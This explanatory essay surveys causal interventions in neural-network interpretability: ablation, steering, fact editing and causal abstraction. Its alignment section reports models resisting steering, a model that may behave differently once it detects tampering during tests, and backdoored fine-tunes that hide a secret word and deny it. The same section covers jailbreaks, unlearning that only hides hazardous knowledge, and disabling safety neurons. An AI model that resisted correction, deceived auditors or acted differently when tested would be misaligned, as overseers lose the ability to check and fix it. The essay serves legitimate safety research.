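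### Sufficient, necessary, specific and unique

| Claim | Meaning | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The group can produce the behaviour | Give the group the activations that go with the behaviour, on prompts where the behaviour doesn't normally occur |
| Necessary | The behaviour fails without the group | Ablate the group and leave everything else alone |
| Specific | The group affects this behaviour and not others | Ablate the group and test many other behaviours |
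| Unique | No other group can do the same job | Search for separate groups that also pass, and find none |

Even with only two neurons, A and B, a neuron can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. This happens when either A or B can produce the answer by itself. If a later neuron instead multiplies their outputs, the answer requires both, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

In Du and colleagues' arithmetic study, the model gave almost no correct answers when the selected neurons were switched off, which is evidence that it needs them for arithmetic. Altering the neurons for two digits usually produced the chosen final digit, which suggests that changing those neurons is enough to control it. Neither result shows that the neurons are used only for arithmetic, or that no others could serve the same purpose.

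"Sufficient" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Flipping a switch is sufficient to turn on a lamp only if the wiring and the power station are working. Most steering experiments show sufficiency in this weak sense, since the rest of the network keeps running normally. The faithfulness test that Arora and colleagues used for verb agreement is stronger, because it ablates everything the method could have chosen but left out of the group.

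Eswar and colleagues are unusually careful to claim only that the rows they zero are sufficient and specific. They make "no claim of necessity or uniqueness", since different methods installed the same behaviour through largely different rows. By "specific" they mean only that zeroing random rows in the same layers doesn't reproduce the effect. This rules out the explanation that any similar damage would do the same, but it doesn't show what else the rows affect.

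They also answer a common objection to ablation, that the damage may come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Their main measure is the difference between two ablations of equal size, one of the highest-ranked rows and one of the lowest-ranked. In Llama 3.1 8B, with rows ranked by integrated gradients and 30% of them zeroed, perplexity was about 1.4 million after zeroing the highest-ranked rows and 98 after zeroing the lowest-ranked. The comparison cancels out any disruption common to both ablations, but the disruptions may not be equal. Zeroing a row that always has a large output moves the model much further from its normal state than zeroing one that is usually near zero, even if neither carries any information about the text.

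### What an intervention adds to a correlation

A neuron can be active on every question about capitals without helping to answer any of them. An earlier neuron might detect such questions and cause both this neuron's activity and the answer. For this reason, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes, classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations, detect correlations rather than causes.

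The usual philosophical basis for inferring causes from interventions is the interventionist view of causation, which James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this view, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to control X completely, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. A drug trial approximates these conditions by assigning patients at random. An experiment on a model comes much closer, because the researcher's code sets the activation regardless of the prompt. The researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the intervention while keeping everything else the same, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

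The argument for intervening is strong, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Nearly every neuron changes some logit a little on some prompt, so nearly every neuron is a cause of something. The size of the effect and how widely it holds are what matter. The second is close to what Woodward calls invariance, which means that a relationship continues to hold as conditions change.

*Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) distinguishes hard from soft interventions. A hard intervention sets a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, while a soft one changes the variable but leaves those causes acting on it. Clamping and most forms of ablation are hard, because the new activation no longer depends on the prompt. Scaling an activation or adding a constant to it is soft.

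Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on questions about capitals and 0 on recipes. Doubling the activation, a soft intervention, changes the answers about capitals and leaves the recipes unchanged. Clamping it at 5 everywhere, a hard intervention, might make the model mention Paris in a soup recipe, which would show that the neuron can produce capitals but not that it ever does so in recipes normally. The soft intervention is therefore better evidence of the neuron's ordinary role, but the hard one is better for comparing prompts because it keeps the neuron's activation the same on all of them, so any remaining difference must come from elsewhere.

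An intervention can also support a particular mechanism if it confirms a prediction as risky as the model answering "Sacramento" to the Dallas question. That answer would be hard to explain unless the model represented a state at some step between processing the city and naming the capital.

### From reading a language to controlling it

Researchers have long been able to tell from a model's activations which language it is processing. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether the same information controls the language of the reply. The experiments used seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated about 1.32 million texts.

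At each layer, Srivastav took the 150 directions along which the residual stream varied most and picked the one that best separated two languages, such as English and Chinese. If d is that direction and Δ is the average distance between the languages along it, steering changes the residual stream to

h + α·Δ·d,

so α = 1 moves it by the ordinary distance from one language to the other.

Steering Qwen 3.5-2B at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the characters in its replies Chinese when it would otherwise have written English. A random push of the same length gave 2.7%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random push and 89.0% with no push. The direction therefore controls the output in a way that a random push of the same size does not.

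Five times the normal distance is well outside the model's usual range, so this result alone can't show how the model normally chooses a language. A smaller push from Spanish to Chinese is more informative, since α = 1 at layer 20 was enough for complete control, with little repetition.

The evidence for necessity is weaker. Srivastav removed the language direction on prompts that normally produce Chinese, by setting its value to the average over both languages. In the early and middle layers, the replies stayed close to the usual 89.0% Chinese, although the direction there had been the best of 150 at separating the languages. At the final layer, the share fell to 17.6%. The earlier information may be readable but unused, or later layers may recover the language from other directions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Srivastav concludes that the direction is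 a useful part of a broader representation, but does not claim that it is strictly necessary.

English also seems to be a default. In all eight comparisons between English and another language, steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of the texts steered towards English were successful and free of heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered away from it. A switch to English is therefore weaker evidence that a direction represents "English", because disrupting whatever keeps the model writing in Chinese may be enough to cause the switch.

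Counting characters can also overstate an intervention's success. On 200 multiple-choice science questions, strong steering put Chinese into every reply, but no reply contained a valid answer. The intervention caused Chinese characters to appear without causing the model to answer the questions in Chinese.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have a longer history of removing parts and drawing conclusions from what stops working. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated a nearly identical chip with 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

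"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games. Because some were necessary for only a single game, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

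Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. If only one of the tested games needs a transistor's operation, only that game fails when the transistor is disabled, but another game might need the same operation.

An effect on only one behaviour is very weak evidence of specificity until a researcher has tested many behaviours. Suppose a transistor serves an operation that 30% of all programs use. The chance that exactly one of three games uses it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or about 44%. With 46 independent tests, the number of tasks Han and colleagues used, the chance of seeing an effect on exactly one would be about one in 700,000. Real tasks overlap, so the true chance would be higher.

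The analogy with language models is good in some respects, since both systems are fully open to experiment, consist of many similar units, and use many operations at once for a broad task. "Neurons for reasoning" could easily be neurons that handle the format of a reasoning test. The H-Neurons, which Gao and colleagues found using trivia questions, likewise affected much more than trivia.

The chip experiment was also cruder than the best work on neurons. It measured only whether a game started, with no equivalent of a specific prediction such as "Sacramento". A transistor also has no output vector to compare with a vocabulary. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the experiment could have isolated one function, perhaps by having the chip run the same mathematical operation at every step. Pairs of sentences that differ only in "parent" and "parents"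 come close to isolating one function in a language model. The warning therefore applies most strongly to neurons chosen for broad abilities and tested with a benchmark score.

What a successful intervention shows also depends on what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording wanted an account like the one engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form adders and registers. Sharkey and colleagues set a more practical standard, that knowledge of a network's mechanisms should let us predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve other practical goals. The list of lesions meets neither standard. It lets us predict what will happen if we remove the same transistor and start the same game, but hardly anything about a game that wasn't tested.

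### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues made the best-known claim to have found where language models keep particular facts. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most when a model filled in the missing word of a factual statement. They identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%.

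Pairs of facts with different relations, such as a capital city and an employer, shared almost no knowledge neurons. Pairs with the same relation shared 1.23 on average, more than a quarter of a typical group. Some of the neurons for "the capital of Canada" may therefore be neurons for capitals in general.

A 29% fall in the probability of the right answer is a causal effect, but it often won't change the model's answer. If the fall is relative, a probability of 0.60 drops to about 0.43, and the right answer probably still ranks first. The result supports the claim that these neurons contribute to recalling the fact. The word "knowledge" suggests the much larger claim that the fact is stored in them.

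Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They searched BERT, an older text model, for the neurons behind the choice between "this" and "these", and found one neuron for singular words and another for plural. The plural neuron appeared in every pair they searched that contained "these" or "those". Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same layers.

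When Niu and colleagues suppressed the plural neuron, "these" and "those" became less likely, as expected, and so did "both" and "several", which they hadn't used in the search. These results fit a neuron for plural grammar that generalises well, but "scattered" also became less likely, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The neuron seems to track which words usually appear with plural nouns, a pattern that the grammatical rule describes only roughly. The researchers found this by testing words whose probability should not have changed if the label "plural" were accurate.

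Editing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. In earlier tests on facts, which Niu and colleagues cite, the method produced the desired new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data. They conclude that the neurons hold "token expression patterns" and that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

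This is a fair criticism of the label, but groups of two to five neurons may be too small. Arora and colleagues later needed about 200 neurons for near-complete control of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model and the task were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the method of Dai and colleagues found a few of the largest contributors and left most of the others unaltered.

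### Editing a fact without finding it

Rewriting a fact in the weights works much more often than turning a few neurons up or down. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one MLP layer's output weights so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject. Niu and colleagues measured success rates of 96% to 100% on the edited statements in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B.

The edits were much less reliable when the same fact was expressed in other ways. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. In earlier work, Yao and colleagues tested whether models also updated facts that follow from an edit. For example, changing someone's university from Trinity College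 to Harvard should also change the city where they studied from Dublin to Boston. Edits passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple rewordings.

The tests aren't all equally fair. Niu and colleagues also expected the edited model to complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but "Italy" is still a correct answer, so an unchanged output is reasonable. A model may also store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case editing one would leave the other unchanged even if the researcher had found the right place. The failure in the toothache example is harder to explain in these ways.

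ROME's inventors chose which layers to edit with a method called causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer knows the answer. Then the researcher restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers at one token and measures how much of the answer comes back:

tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised)).

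In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" was originally 0.923 and fell to 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. Layers with a large effect carry information about the fact, so they seem the natural place to edit it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

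rewrite score = (p(new answer, after) − p(new answer, before)) / (1 − p(new answer, before)).

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

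Part of the reason is that nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for any measure of location to predict. Edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%, and the average was above 96% at every layer except the last, which presumably accounts for most of the variation between layers. The high success rate is also the main problem with treating a successful edit as proof of location. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other models, data and editing methods.

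They also tried versions of the task that resembled causal tracing more closely. In the closest version, where the edit had to restore the true answer on the noised sentence, the tracing effect did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. Two procedures that seem to concern the same fact may therefore measure different things. Rewriting adds a new signal strong enough to override the old one, wherever the old one came from, so it shows that intervening at the site is sufficient to change the answer. Ablation removes a signal, so it is the better test of whether the model was using that site.

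Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at a location suggested by localisation doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit must be made there, or that it is the best place to make it. Researchers can settle these questions only by making the same edit elsewhere, which many earlier studies had not done.

### Several paths to the same fact

The mismatch is less puzzling if several parts of a model supply the same fact. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up in favor of the right answer.

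Suppose a model's top answer, "Italy", leads the next candidate by 5 logits, and three mechanisms each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing any one leaves a lead of 3, so the answer stays the same and no mechanism seems necessary. Removing all three turns the lead into a deficit of 1. A researcher who records the logits would see the lead drop by 2 each time a mechanism is removed, which recording only the top answer would miss. Each mechanism here contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present, unlike in self-repair, where removing one part changes what the others contribute.

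*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives more direct evidence against uniqueness. It looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B need to process the subject of a fact in order to produce the answer. The sets often skipped layers, and the models had several equivalent sets for the same subject and fact. A researcher could therefore show that one path is sufficient and then find that blocking it changes nothing.

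Shone and Dunlap reached a more hopeful conclusion at the level of neurons. Breaking a fact usually means changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact and formed several interpretable paths, so facts can be spread out and still be readable.

A search for the four neurons that hold a fact will probably fail for most facts. A larger group whose outputs all relate to, say, Italy and Rome is a more plausible target, and the researcher can predict that switching it off will also affect answers to other questions about Italy. Such a group would be a cause of many answers, so it would be wrong to call it specific to the Colosseum.

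### Success through an unused pathway

An intervention can produce the right change through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It affects methods that copy the value along a direction in a model's activations from one prompt to another.

In an invented example, a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is 4 on plural subjects and 0 on singular subjects, but nothing later in the network uses it. h₂ is always 0 on these prompts, but later layers do use it, and each unit increase in h₂ would add 1 to the logit of "are". Other parts of the network determine the model's choice of verb.

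Now a search finds the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which gives equal weight to both. On a plural prompt, the value along v is 4 × 0.71, or about 2.8. On a singular prompt it is 0. Copying the plural value into the singular run adds 2.8·v, which is about (2, 2):

| | h₁ | h₂ | Change in the logit of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular prompt, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural prompt, unaltered | 4 | 0 | 0 |
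| Singular prompt, altered along v | 2 | 2 | +2 |

The direction v separates singular from plural perfectly, and altering it makes "are" more likely, as predicted. But v combines two values, and the one that tracks the subject has no effect on the verb. The intervention works through the other, activating a dormant pathway that affects the verb but never tracks the subject. This satisfies Woodward's conditions, since changing v can affect the verb, but in normal use nothing changes v in a way that does.

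In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At least 10,240 independent combinations of neuron activations therefore cancel out and have no effect on the rest of the network. A trained search can pick up information from these combinations and attach it to a direction that does have an effect.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in practice, and also showed a genuine success on a task whose mechanism earlier work had traced. They connected the problem to edits like ROME, and this connection may explain part of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. As a check, they suggest removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore and repeating the intervention. In the example, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 on both prompts, so copying it does nothing and the apparent success disappears.

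Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that the proposed definition also classifies some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute is mainly about how common the problem is and how to define it. The two-number example shows that the problem is possible, so a researcher who has trained a direction can't rule it out without testing.

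Copying whole neuron activations avoids the problem in the example because h₂ would stay at 0, which is an advantage over searching for arbitrary directions. But clamping units far above their normal activations, as Yu and colleagues did, or scaling a group by a large negative factor can also activate pathways that are normally inactive. Copying activations for only part of the network can create combinations that never occur together. Evidence from small changes, within the range of values the neurons actually take, is least open to this objection.

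### Causal abstraction

Ablation leaves a lot of freedom in interpreting the result. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to language tasks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), removes much of it by requiring the researcher to write down a complete algorithm and test each of its steps. For the Dallas question, the algorithm might be:

1. Find the state that contains the city.
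2. Work out what the question asks for, such as the capital or the largest city.
3. Give the answer for that state.

The researcher assigns a group of neurons to each intermediate result and then swaps activations between questions. Suppose the original question asks for the capital of the state that a Texas city is in, so the answer is "Austin". If the "state" group takes its activations from a question about Oakland, the answer should change to "Sacramento". If only the group that represents what is being asked for takes its activations from a question about the largest city in Oakland's state, the answer should change to "Houston", because the state is still Texas. A swap from a question about Houston's state should leave "Austin" unchanged, because Houston is also in Texas.

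The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

accuracy = number of swaps with the answer the algorithm gives / total number of swaps.

Fifty questions allow 50 × 49 = 2,450 swaps for each group, and the algorithm predicts an answer for each swap. A model that had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would fail the test, because it would have no separate representation of Texas to change. The test also includes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, which people tend to omit when they look for impressive changes. A high score supports a claim about how the steps fit together, which neither a list of important neurons nor a single successful edit can do.

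The standard is only as strict as the rules for matching neurons to steps. Researchers often allow a learned transformation between the activations and the algorithm's variables, because a variable may not line up with individual neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for naming the recipient in a sentence, and scored 100%. Those models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, so the match came from the transformation.

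A fixed group of neurons is a far less flexible match, which makes a high score more convincing. But there are about 10³¹ ways to choose six neurons from the 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a thorough enough search might find six that pass a short test by luck. Testing the group on new questions guards against this, as does running the entire procedure, including the search, on a copy of the model with random weights. If the procedure finds a "state" group there too, the group it found in the trained model is no evidence that the model works out the state.

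## Whether neuron edits can be relied on for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend, including in situations they didn't foresee. If an edit to an email assistant fails, someone gets a few unwanted exclamation marks. An edit that should stop a model from deceiving users or breaking into other people's computers has to work when nobody is checking the result. To be dependable, it would have to:

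- work on inputs that nobody has tested
- survive further training
- be hard to undo
- reach harmful behaviours that nobody has identified yet

Some uses of neurons don't need all four. A developer might use neurons to diagnose whether and why a model misbehaves, or to make a narrow repair that corrects one known fault. A general safeguard would have to prevent serious harm whatever the fault and whoever is using the model.

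| Requirement | Diagnosis | Narrow repair | General safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on untested inputs | Useful, but other checks may catch a miss | Needed wherever the fault can occur | Needed everywhere, including on hostile prompts |
| Survives further training | Not needed if the developer repeats the diagnosis | Needed, unless the developer repeats the repair | Needed |
| Hard to undo | Not needed | Depends on who holds the weights | Needed |
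| Reaches unidentified behaviours | The main purpose | Not needed | Needed |

### Untested inputs

Testing alone can't support very strong claims about safety. A run of 300 random tests without a failure can rule out failure rates much above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests. Even that result would apply only to inputs like those tested, and people who want the harmful behaviour will look for unusual prompts that bring it back.

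Understanding the neurons could reduce the need for testing, because a researcher who knows what else a neuron does can predict where an edit will go wrong. Tigges and colleagues sort each neuron's important activations into "modes", which differ in how the neuron interacts with the rest of the network. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. But one neuron that mainly concerns Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. If that mode accounted for one in 500 of the neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 82% of the time. Researchers who had found the mode would know to test how switching the neuron off affects the model's handling of weather reports.

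This works only if the list of modes is complete, including for strange inputs. testingthewaters points out that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations nobody had planned for, and that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on companies' private models. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, so size alone may not be an obstacle. Still, knowing a neuron's usual role doesn't guarantee its effect on every prompt. For example, when Eswar and colleagues installed refusal by zeroing weight rows, the model also refused many harmless requests.

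### Further training

Developers keep training models that already work, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Further training could also undo the effect of an edit stored in the model's weights, either by overwriting those weights or by leaving them unchanged and restoring the old behaviour through other neurons.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied how two faults change during later training. One was repetition, and the other was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion regardless of its merits. Across 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, they used a penalised classifier, much like the one in the H-Neurons study, to find neurons that accompany each fault. They then looked for a few combinations of those neurons that account for most of the variation when the fault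 occurs. If z is the model's position along these combinations on a given input, the probability of the fault is roughly

p ≈ σ(β·(z + τ)),

where σ rises from 0 to 1, β is how strongly each combination affects the behaviour, and τ shifts the threshold.

Later training could reduce sycophancy by changing which combinations of neurons matter, by making the model enter the relevant states less often (a change in z), or by weakening the effect of those states (a change in β or τ). If the combinations change, an edit made before that training may now target the wrong neurons. If only β or τ changes, the edit still targets the right neurons but may need a different strength.

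To measure how much the combinations change, Wang and colleagues compare the old and new ones by the angles between them:

overlap = average of cos²θ over the angles θ.

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same directions and 0 if they are at right angles. A single combination that turned by 30° would have an overlap of 0.75.

They found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, substantially changed the combinations. Training with rewards, which scores the model's own replies, changed the behaviour but left the combinations largely in place. A developer should therefore expect to search for the neurons again after supervised fine-tuning, but recalibrating the edit may be enough after reward training. These results cover only two faults, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. A penalised classifier may also choose differently between equally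 informative neurons, which could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training. This is compatible with the other result, because a neuron that adds "John" may keep doing so after fine-tuning while the model uses it on different prompts or with different neurons. Labels for single neurons may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of the neurons behind a behaviour.

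### Undoing an edit

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* found that safety behaviour in open-weight models can depend on a small share of the model's components. Anyone who holds the weights can switch that behaviour off, so no edit stored in the weights can be a general safeguard against them. A company that runs a model on its own servers is better protected, because its users can write prompts but can't change the weights.

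Strengthening safety neurons may help against such users. Zhao (2026) proposed SafeTuning, a fine-tuning method that reinforces the neurons most important for safety. In several models, it reduced the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and outperformed four other defences. The method could make a model less helpful, since Chen and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness share many neurons. The jailbreak results also don't show that the reinforced behaviour would survive further training by someone with the weights.

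### Whether models notice or resist steering

A model can also counteract an edit while it is running. One way is self-repair, which requires only that later neurons respond to a missing signal. In 2026, McKenzie and colleagues described a more striking case, which they called "endogenous steering resistance". When they used learned features to steer models off topic, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovered mid-reply and gave a better answer while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often.

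If this kind of resistance grows with model size, results from small models may overstate how well steering works on large ones. Resistance could protect a model from someone steering it towards harm, but it could also hinder a developer steering it to correct a fault.

Other researchers have tested whether a model can report that someone has altered its activations. In an experiment described in Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026), they added a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Claude Opus, with nothing in the prompt to suggest it. The model reported the change about one time in five. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without any alteration, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

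A model that detects only one in five alterations cannot be relied on to report them, but even this detection rate could interfere with safety tests. If each of 20 steered conversations had an independent one-in-five chance of detection, the model would have about a 99% chance of reporting at least one alteration. It might then behave differently because it was responding to the test. However, the experiment measured only reporting, and a model that can report a change may be unable to resist it.

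### Hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models

The hardest requirement is that edits work on behaviours nobody has identified. Most methods of finding neurons compare examples of a behaviour with examples that lack it, which an auditor can't do for an unknown behaviour. Shone and Dunlap instead compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This can show what has changed even if the behaviour never appears during the audit.

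Some of the test models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Others showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it.

凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two posts, gives the results of a blind test. The researchers gathered 68 adapters, small additions that fine-tune an existing model. They took 63 from public sources and trained the other five themselves. Fifty-eight produced hidden behaviours, such as stating a false fact or assuming the user's gender, and ten were clean controls. With one group of adapters, the model hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it when someone guessed correctly.

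The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each model and no information about its training. It audited the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, making 174 audits per set:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest direction of change from fine-tuning | 61% |
| All of the above, plus neuron readouts | 75% |

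The neurons added 14 percentage points, or about 24 more correct audits. Steering along the direction of change produced the larger part of the gain, 21 points. In 凤凰网's model-by-model comparison, the auditor with neuron readouts did better on 31 of the 68 models and worse on one.

One model had a hidden tendency to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readouts still identified it in all three attempts. This is the best evidence in the study that neuron readouts can help find behaviour that is missing from the outputs, because reading the same outputs more carefully could not have helped.

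The percentages leave out false alarms, which matter a lot if most of the models a company audits are harmless. Auditing ten clean models three times each gives only 30 chances to see a false alarm, and even if there were none in 30 independent audits, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The judge was also Claude Opus 5.5, which compared each answer with a description of the model's training. A company that suspects an unknown fault has no such description.

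Narrow fine-tuning may make the task easier than it would be in practice. It leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them. Commercial models train for a long time on many subjects at once, so the important changes may be harder to separate from the rest. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. If the model learned the behaviour in pretraining, both copies will have it.

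Removing an unknown behaviour is harder than finding one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, without using any knowledge of the trigger. They built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with hidden bad behaviour. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

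A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. This suggests that an auditor should find the behaviour before trying to repair it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a user relying on those tests could mistake a broken model for a safe one.

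### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some developers use unlearning, a kind of further training, to make a model lose hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity. The usual measure is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, and a low score seems to show that the knowledge is gone. According to 凤凰网, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

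Shone and Dunlap also measured which of the four written answers each model assigned the highest probability, without asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The researchers conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

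Studying neurons helped to show that the methods can work without deleting anything. Some act like a backdoor that disrupts the model's processing when the text is about cybersecurity. Others seem to suppress the answer after the model has largely worked it out.

The result fits Deeb and Roger's 2024 finding that accuracy on supposedly deleted facts could return to 88% of its original level. But the new test has limits. A correct answer might rank first because it is worded more plausibly than the wrong options. Testing a model that never learned the subject would show how often this happens. The other nine models might also retain the knowledge in a form the test can't detect. And because several of the 23 models may share an unlearning method, the failure rate for unlearning methods in general could differ from 14 in 23.

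Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile when users of a closed service can't change the weights, because a model that reliably withholds dangerous answers is safer than one that gives them. But the low score doesn't prove that the weights are safe to release.

If a researcher switches off a group of neurons and the model stops naming the author of a novel, the group may have been necessary for recalling the author, or only for saying the name. Asking in other ways, such as with a multiple-choice question or a request for other books by the same author, would help distinguish these explanations.

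### Building a removable part

Removing a capability would be easier if training had put it in a known place. Cloud and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2024, called gradient routing. In ordinary training, each example can change almost every weight in the model. Gradient routing restricts which weights an example can change. In its simplest form, the update to weight i is

change in weight i = −η·m_i(x)·(∂L/∂weight i),

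where L is the loss, η sets the size of the step, and the mask m_i(x) is 1 if example x may change that weight and 0 if it may not.

A developer who wants to isolate biology, for example, could reserve some neurons in each layer and mask the training updates so that biology texts change only those neurons' weights. Deleting the reserved neurons after training should then remove most of the biology. Cloud and colleagues trained a small image network to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. They also localised capabilities when they had labelled only some of the relevant data.

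The model may tolerate missing labels because, once the reserved neurons have learned a topic, training pushes the other neurons much less to learn it too. The pressure to raise the right token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose an unlabelled biology text comes up late in training. Without the reserved neurons, p would be 0.1 and the pressure would be 0.9. If the reserved neurons already raise p to 0.95, the pressure is only 0.05, or 18 times smaller.

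*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refines this idea with a method called selective gradient masking. It also switches off the reserved part of the model during training on text labelled as ordinary, so the rest learns to work without it. The researchers removed one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method kept more useful knowledge for a given amount of forgetting than leaving out the texts labelled for removal. Relearning the removed material to the original level took seven times as many training steps as after a common unlearning method.

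Requiring seven times as many steps is a real improvement in resistance, but an attacker willing to do the extra work could still succeed. The tests also used models far smaller than today's leading systems. If the pattern holds in larger models, the greatest benefit would be that a developer could keep the complete model for approved researchers and release a copy with the reserved part deleted.

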